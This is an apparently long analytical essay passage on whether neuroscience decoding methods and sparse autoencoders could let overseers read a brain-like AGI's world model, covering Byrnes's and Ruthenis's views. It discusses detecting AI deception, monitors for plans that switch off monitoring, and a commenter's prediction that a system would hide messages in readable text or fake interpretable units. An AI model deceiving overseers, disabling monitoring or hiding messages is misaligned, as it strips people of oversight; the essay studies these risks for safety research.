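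Later work points to further instability. *PhysSAE* (2026) compared autoencoders trained from different random starting points on the same activity, taken from networks that solve physics equations. The best-matched features had an average cosine similarity of about 0.35, where 1 means an identical direction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the subspaces are more consistent than the individual features. That would leave an ambiguity like the one between the colour and shape cells and cells P and Q, two sets that span the same plane.

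Barin-Pacela and colleagues trace the main weakness of autoencoders to the directions they learn. In their simulations, autoencoders failed on new combinations of concepts. Replacing the encoder with a careful search for each input did not help, because the learned directions were substantially wrong, but the same search was nearly perfect with the true directions. On activity from the language model Gemma-2-2B, a sparse search using directions learned in a different way beat standard autoencoders on all eight datasets.

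If the variable is already known, using labels to find it is still the better choice. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which autoencoder features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines at detecting known concepts. This is compatible with using autoencoders to find unknown concepts, as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends.

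### Attempts on brain data

Neuroscientists have begun to borrow these tools, although nobody has shown that brains use superposition. Longon and colleagues, whose simulations showed that superposition can hide a match between two networks, also compared image-recognition networks with the human brain. They had too few brain recordings to train a reliable autoencoder, so they trained autoencoders only on the networks. They then predicted fMRI responses in high-level visual cortex from either the networks' original units or the autoencoders' features. The features raised predictive accuracy by 13.9% for ResNet50 and by 3.5% for a vision transformer. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders might be constructing new representations instead of undoing superposition. The gain is evidence about the networks' code, not the brain's.

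In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on brain activity. They used fMRI recordings from eight people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs, and added responses to 120,000 more photographs, predicted by a model that translates images into brain activity. They broke each visual region's responses into patterns, using autoencoders and other methods. Language models suggested what the photographs behind some of the patterns had in common, which produced a list of about 1,300 concepts. The language models then marked which photographs showed each concept. The researchers counted a concept as found if at least one pattern responded most strongly to a set of photographs that mostly showed it, with an allowance for rare concepts.

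| Method | Concepts found, measured responses only | With predicted responses added |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| Principal component analysis | 20 | 78 |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | 19 | 61 |
| Independent component analysis | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 104 | 219 |

Autoencoders did best on both measured and predicted responses, and their advantage on measured responses is large. Some of that advantage may come only from proposing more patterns, since a concept counts as covered if a single pattern matches it. Autoencoders yielded about 9,000 interpretable patterns. Independent component analysis yielded 226, but it covered nearly as many concepts once it was given predicted responses. However, patterns found in predicted responses partly reflect the model that produced those responses.

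In a region that responds to bodies, 84% of the concepts were shared between pairs of people and 61% among all eight. But the overlap between pairs was significantly above chance in only two of nine regions. Wasserman and colleagues say that confirming the new findings will take targeted experiments. The patterns are also made of voxels, so they cannot show how single neurons mix features.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, studied 438 single neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. They used a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network trained to predict its responses, to screen 1.2 million photographs. A language model described what the 15 images that excited the twin most had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the description. The researchers then adjusted the pictures' position, size and angle and measured the twin's responses. In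 V4, the best new picture excited the twin more than 95% of natural images did for 96.1% of neurons, compared with 8.8% for random pictures adjusted the same way. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron also worked for 97.6% of the V4 neurons with enough baseline activity to test, but for only 56.6% in V1.

These results show that words can capture what drives a typical V4 neuron. But most of the V4 descriptions combined form, colour and texture, so having a description doesn't mean that the neuron codes a single variable. The test also covered only the extremes of a neuron's response, so it would be of little use for a decoder that needs the whole tuning curve. Lad and colleagues tested the new pictures only on the twins, so they would have missed any error in a twin's predictions of its neuron's responses.

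### Decodable and used

Decoding a variable from a population shows that the information is there. Pohl and colleagues call a response "functional" only if later processes use that information. In their example, an animal or person judges whether an apple is ripe. Activity might spill over from the area that represents ripeness into one that plays no part in the decision. A third area might monitor the person's own actions and so carry information about ripeness, because people tend to eat ripe apples. A decoder would be able to read ripeness from all three areas.

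Researchers often keep their decoders linear to narrow this gap. A flexible decoder can read an object's category from early visual areas, but the brain may have no comparable mechanism there. A linear decoder computes a weighted sum, which a single downstream neuron could plausibly do too, so a successful linear readout is better evidence that the information is usable. It is still not evidence that the information is used, as Llama's birth-year directions show.

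How well a variable can be decoded from activity may not show how much that activity affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on a counting task. In the last layer, decoders could read the count from the patches that showed the objects, but replacing those patches' activity did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing it flipped the answer even though decoders recovered little about the count.

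Interventions in brains are less precise. There is strong evidence that area MT contributes to motion perception. Besides the stimulation experiment that biased what monkeys reported, Pohl and colleagues cite chemical lesions in monkeys that impaired motion perception specifically, and magnetic stimulation of the corresponding human area that did the same. The evidence is more mixed for the lateral intraparietal area, whose neurons carry signals about decisions. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* describes experiments in which silencing these neurons shifted free choices between targets but left judgments of motion intact. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions* summarises other inactivation work, which found that the area does help monkeys evaluate stimuli that matter to the task.

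Part of the disagreement may come from the brain's ability to adapt. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* reports that monkeys compensated for the inactivation on two time scales. When an experiment shows no deficit, other areas may have already taken over by the time the animal was tested.

Silencing a mixed neuron such as cell P would damage the codes for both colour and shape, so a change in behaviour would not show which variable the animal had been using. The experimenter would have to change activity along the colour direction alone, as Emneby and colleagues did for birth year, or remove the colour subspace and leave the others in place.

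### Codes that move

A decoder also goes out of date when the neural code changes. Some changes take a fraction of a second, like the face cells' shift from detecting a face to telling individuals apart in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*. Others take weeks, which neuroscientists call representational drift. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* found that decoders fitted to one day's recordings from the parietal cortex lost accuracy steadily as the days between fitting and testing increased.

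Part of the drift may come from behaviour. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes some of it to changes in how the animal takes in a stimulus. An experimenter who does not track these changes will mistake their effect for a change in the neural code.

Evidence from primates on whether a decoder keeps working over time is thin, because few laboratories have recorded the same neurons for long. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* used ultrasound to image activity in small patches of two monkeys' parietal cortex and trained decoders for the direction of an intended eye movement. Without retraining, the decoders stayed above chance for more than 100 days in one monkey and more than 900 in the other. Above-chance decoding is a modest standard, and ultrasound averages over many neurons, so individual cells could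 change their tuning while the patch kept its overall preference.

An experimenter can refit the decoder at intervals, but each refit requires new labels. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) suggests an option that needs fewer labels. Drift in the parietal and visual cortex did not look like an accumulation of small, evenly spread changes. If a few neurons change abruptly while the others remain stable, an adaptive readout can use the stable ones to maintain its estimate and identify what has changed.

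The number of averages an experimenter needs also depends on how context affects the code. If each of five contexts only shifts the activity by a fixed amount, an experimenter with ten yes-no variables needs 15 averages, which is 11 in one context and one more in each of the other four. If every context rearranges the code, the experimenter needs 55. In the monkeys with the hidden rule, context may have shifted the activity of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex at some moments of a trial and rearranged its code at others.

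## What this implies for reading the world model of a brain-like AGI

Having to refit a decoder now and then is a nuisance in a laboratory, but it could be the main difficulty for someone overseeing a machine that never stops learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a brain-like AGI to be such a machine, if engineers ever build one. He uses the term for an artificial general intelligence with learning algorithms similar to the brain's. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, describes the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict the world, plans with its predictions, and learns from rewards which plans to prefer.

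### The parts of a brain-like AGI

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part "learns from scratch", meaning its signals are useless at first and become useful only through learning. He puts more than 90% of the human brain's volume in this learning subsystem, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it as the part that builds a model of the world, generates plans and predicts how well they will work. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Evolution built its circuits, and they supply the rewards, such as pain from a burn or pleasure from eating when hungry. In an AGI, programmers would write most of this part.

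Learned predictors that Byrnes calls thought assessors sit between the two. In the brain, each one learns to use the currently active thought to predict a signal from the steering subsystem, such as the release of a stress hormone. An AGI's designers could choose other targets, such as whether a plan involves being honest.

This division is a hypothesis, and Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists would reject it because they think the cortex comes with innate modules. But even a partly pre-wired cortex has to learn concepts such as "supervisor" or "audit", so an overseer still cannot know in advance which units will carry them.

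### What an overseer would want to read

An overseer would want to know what the system believes about its situation, what results it expects from its plans, and whether it models itself as deceiving someone. AI companies already look for something similar in language models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind on its search for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state".

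None of the cortical experiments recorded a variable quite like these. The closest is the belief that monkeys and people formed about a hidden context, which they had to infer from the outcomes of their actions.

Deception is harder because it combines two facts, that an act deceives someone and that the system itself is acting. Byrnes points out that the second fact matters a great deal, because an AGI that dislikes deceiving people is reassuring, but one that dislikes it when people deceive each other might take drastic steps to stop them.

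### If each unit carries one variable

If one unit is active whenever the system believes that a supervisor is checking its work, engineers who have identified that unit can read the belief from its activity alone. They can also force the unit on or off and see whether that changes how carefully the system works.

Identifying the unit is the hard part. An overseer would collect the situations that activate it most strongly and guess what they share. If supervisors only check during working hours, a unit that follows the time of day would look like one that tracks supervision, just as a cell that prefers red apples can appear to encode ripeness. A few checks at night would expose that mistake, but others are harder to anticipate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that features in language models often proved vaguer than researchers had believed. One that seemed to mean "God" might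 respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Algorithms had extracted those features from many units, but the names came from the same kind of guessing.

Planning adds another ambiguity, because a system that plans has to consider situations that are not real. The unit could be active because the system believes a supervisor is checking, or because it is working out what it would do if one were. The overseer would also need to determine whether the system is treating a thought as fact or supposition.

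### If variables have clean directions across many units

Suppose instead that two units mix deception with who is deceiving, and respond like cells P and Q. The last two columns are linear readouts.

| Thought | Unit P | Unit Q | 0.8P − 0.6Q | 1.4P + 0.2Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else is honest | 6 | 18 | −6 | 12 |
| Someone else deceives | 22 | 6 | 14 | 32 |
| The system is honest | 18 | 34 | −6 | 32 |
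| The system deceives | 34 | 22 | 14 | 52 |

Books and films provide plenty of labelled examples of other people's deception. A decoder trained on the first two rows produces the readout in the fourth column, which also separates the last two rows. Adding the direction for who is acting gives the readout in the fifth column, which exceeds 42 only when the system itself deceives.

This geometry would help with what Byrnes calls the first-person problem, which is how to turn labelled examples of other people's behaviour into a preference about the system's own behaviour. He does not know whether it is solvable. The alternative is to let the system act and label what it does, which he considers dangerous because some of the actions could do harm and the labels could not distinguish dishonesty from getting caught.

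The overseer cannot assume the structure is parallel, though. Confirming that the code for deception carries over from other people to the system requires examples of the system's own deception, which are scarce. If the two steps were at right angles, as in the population with the match cell, the decoder would score perfectly on every film but be at chance on the last two rows.

The labels can also mislead. Films usually reveal their liars, so a decoder trained on them could learn to detect exposed lies rather than lies in general. It could also find a direction that the system does not use, as with the accurate birth-year decoders in Llama-2-7B. Engineers can check for this by changing the activity along that direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to detect lies with features extracted from language models have generally failed to outperform simpler methods.

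### If the mixing has no structure

Suppose a linear readout is trained to detect whether a plan ends with the system's monitoring switched off. If each unit responds to its own random combination of the plan's other features, such as the tools it uses, the people it involves and the reason for it, the readout could be perfect on the plans it was trained on and still be at chance on a plan with a new combination of features. An overseer who trusted the test score would be falsely reassured, since the plans that matter most are those nobody thought to include.

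Covering every combination would take far too many labelled examples, so it might be better to read the activity somewhere else. Byrnes thinks several parts of the brain expand their inputs through locally random connections, as the granule cells of the cerebellum do. If a machine did the same, its engineers would know the wiring and could look for clean directions in the signals entering the expansion.

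Another option is to flag unfamiliar thoughts without interpreting them. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could do this, for example by detecting when several thought assessors disagree in a new way. He expects that understanding the thoughts would be much harder.

The cortex rarely looks this disorderly for the variables that a task depends on. But a clean direction for a variable can be temporary, like the one for context in the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, so anyone reading the AI's world model would have to pick the right moment as well as the right units.

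### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes treats how the units mix variables as a side issue. He gives four reasons not to pin one's hopes on interpretability. Some entries in a world model may be impossible to put into words, like the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charismatic. Carefully studying one entry does not scale to millions. The system keeps learning, so the analysis goes out of date. And a company that keeps pausing its system for study will lose to a less careful competitor.

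Byrnes has also described an example that works as a test of the axis-aligned case. In it, a world model has ten million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, each recording how strongly one node implies another. One connection might mean that a certain brand of tyre tends to go with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody has written that down. A plan is a list of a few thousand node numbers, and he asks how anyone could tell from the list whether the plan would kill 200 million people.

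Even if every node in this example stood for exactly one thing, the world model would still be hard to read. Naming ten million nodes at one minute each would take about 83 years of full-time work. Automation could reduce that work, because language models can already describe what drives a neuron or a feature. At one cent per label, the whole set would cost $100,000. Labelling errors are harder to remove. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a plan with 3,000 nodes would contain about 30 mislabelled ones, and the overseer would not know which ones they were.

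Correct labels would not be enough to show what a plan leads to, because each step could look harmless while the combination caused harm. One response to Byrnes is to run the plan forward in the system's world model and inspect the predicted outcome. He replies that a person consults and edits their world model perhaps five times a second, and that a machine working at human speed would do the same. People could not check every step, and an automatic check would have to know which nodes signal harm. Single-variable units would help here, because a correctly labeled node for "people die" would be easy to monitor during the simulation.

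They would also make constant learning easier to follow. Five edits a second is 432,000 a day, but an edit that only strengthens the link between two named nodes is already readable. The overseer would need to study new nodes and any old ones whose meaning had shifted. How much work this saves depends on how often meanings shift, and the drift in animal recordings suggests that they sometimes would.

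Axis-aligned units would therefore remove the need to search for the right directions in activity space. They would make naming and updating easier, but would not help with concepts that people have no words for. Pausing to look would also take less time, though a competitor who never looked would still be faster. Byrnes calls it a red herring to ask whether a brain-like world model would be easier to read than a language model's, since his four problems would arise in both. He seems right that the problems would arise in both, but too dismissive of their size, which depends heavily on how the units encode variables.

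Byrnes supports interpretability as one part of a plan, and one of his suggestions avoids the unlabelled store. Designers could train thousands of extra thought assessors, perhaps one for each word in the dictionary, to detect whether the current thought has something to do with that word, such as "aardvark" or "abandonment". He hopes this would add only about 1% to the computation needed, but says he does not know. In effect, these assessors are decoders with labels supplied in advance, so they would generalize well if the world model had clean directions and poorly if it mixed variables without structure. Byrnes warns that assessors frozen after training could end up tracking something quite different as the world model changes.

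### Ruthenis's case for reading the world model

Thane Ruthenis, who researches the theory of agents, is much more hopeful. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues that being able to read and edit an AGI's world model would be enough to make it safe, even if its goals and plans stayed opaque. People's goals concern abstract things that no sensor measures directly, but with a readable world model, engineers could find the concept they care about and point the system at it. They could also keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it, which would avoid any bad goals the original system had formed.

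Ruthenis gives two reasons to think this is achievable. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world determines which summaries of it are efficient, so different minds should arrive at similar concepts. The other is that a mind's planner may need any fact at any time, so it has to be able to use every concept in the world model. Ruthenis infers that the concepts must share a consistent format, and that someone who worked out the format could read them all at once instead of one by one.

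This would answer Byrnes's point about scale without requiring single-variable units, because a consistent format is a property of the activity's geometry. If "the system itself is doing this" shifted the activity in the same way for every act, measuring that shift once would be enough for lying, stealing and helping.

The evidence for such a format is mixed. Khosla and colleagues found that individuals share axes to some degree, which fits the idea of convergent concepts. But the position codes for different objects in the human hippocampus are only loosely related, which is far from a format that anyone could decode all at once. Face cells also switch codes partway through a response, so a reader must handle two formats, though it could learn the rule for the switch if there is one.

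Ruthenis acknowledges evidence against a unified store in language models. Editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome changes its answers about the tower, but prompts about Rome do not lead it to mention the tower. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have partly missed the unified store and that current models partly lack one, because only a more general planner would need it.

Commenters on the post dispute the step from consistent formats to useful concepts. One points out that a world model can divide the same situation in many ways, so several concepts may roughly match a human one, and the choice of training determines which of them the system learns. Ruthenis concedes that this may be true of "human values" but expects more definite concepts, such as accepting correction, to have clearer counterparts. Another commenter is very optimistic about finding concepts for objects such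 as chairs but very pessimistic about values, because many methods seem able to learn objects, while the best-known method for learning values leaves them underdetermined. A third says a concept is readable only if it has a natural definition, the system devotes enough capacity to learning it properly, and people can understand it, which is probably true of trees and dogs.

The variables an overseer wants fall at different points on this range. "A supervisor is checking my work" is near the chairs. Deception is farther from them, because it depends on what one mind wants another to believe, and people disagree about where it begins. Ruthenis's argument also applies less well to plans than to beliefs. A system must be able to read its own earlier plans, but their format may be far more complicated than the world model's and may differ between systems. An overseer could find self-deception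 or deceit in the world model only if the system modelled itself accurately, and Ruthenis thinks a system that advanced is probably not safe to examine.

### Building a readable world model instead

In *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, Ruthenis (2025) proposes building a world model that has no goals attached and is readable from the start, instead of decoding a finished system. An algorithm would compress a large body of data into the shortest description it could find in a language people already understand, such as Python. If the world is made of parts that can be understood one at a time, the shortest description should define each new idea simply in terms of earlier ones. A reader could then trace any term's definition back to familiar code.

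Ruthenis argues that at least one kind of powerful world model is readable to its owner, because people can retrieve and reason with their own concepts. One critic replies that this fails for most expert knowledge. People speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, and scientists often can't explain their sense of which problem to pursue. The same critic guesses, with huge uncertainty, that requiring a world model to be as readable as a person's own would set AI progress back about four generations, so that a readable GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6. Another commenter objects that some Python programs are hard to understand even when they are short. Ruthenis agrees that part of the hope is that modeling the world does not require such programs.

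Byrnes raised a different problem in the same discussion: there is no end to what one could work out about the world, including possible inventions. Ruthenis replied that people do not store such things either. They store the parts and put together the idea of a triangular light bulb only when someone asks for one. This keeps the store small, but it also means that an overseer could not find a dangerous invention by searching the store before the AI had thought of it.

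### How far the cortical evidence carries over

Physiologists sample a few hundred neurons, often in different sessions, and have to guess at behaviour they did not measure. Engineers working on a brain-like AGI could record every unit at every step, replay the same moment with one unit changed, and suppress only one direction of activity. They could also run rotation tests on the whole system and remove subspaces to see which functions fail, neither of which anyone has done with cortical neurons. Once such a system existed, its builders would have little need to infer its code from macaque recordings. Until then, those recordings are one of the few guides to what the system might look like.

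Researchers with complete access to a model still have to choose which variables to test and which conditions to hold out. They can already read every unit of the language models they run, yet Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results.

The cortical experiments also used tasks with a few dozen conditions at most, so they cannot show how a brain arranges a million concepts, most of which it rarely uses. Their finding that the code depended on the demands of the task is more likely to apply to a general system. Such a system would have many tasks to learn, like Johnston and Fusi's simulated networks, so it is more likely to have clean directions for widely used variables than single-variable units. It may have neither for a variable as specialized as its own deceit.

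The case for single-variable units is weaker in machines because it relies partly on the energy that spikes use and on firing rates that cannot fall below zero. Artificial units can take negative values, and nothing forces their designers to limit activity. Designers could add both constraints, but doing so would have several drawbacks.

The easiest drawback to estimate is size. A network that gave each of a million concepts its own unit would need a million units in a layer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues roughly estimate that an overlapping code that a linear readout could still decode would need only about 20,000. Connecting every unit in one layer to every unit in another of the same size takes a trillion weights in the first case and 400 million in the second, 2,500 times fewer. Most concepts have little to do with one another, so the first network could omit many of its connections, which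 would narrow the gap.

The constraints also wouldn't guarantee single-variable units, because mixed codes can be just as efficient when units have thresholds. Strict competition between units is more reliable in theory, but it makes networks hard to train.

Pressure to look readable may make a world model harder to interpret. A commenter on *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* predicts that if a system were forced to keep its world model in ordinary language, its wording would drift towards meanings people don't share, and it would find ways to hide messages in the text. Similarly, training that rewarded units for appearing to track one nameable variable could produce units that are easy to label while the computation that drives behaviour happens elsewhere. Engineers could test for this by removing those units and checking whether the system's behaviour changed in the ways their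 labels implied.
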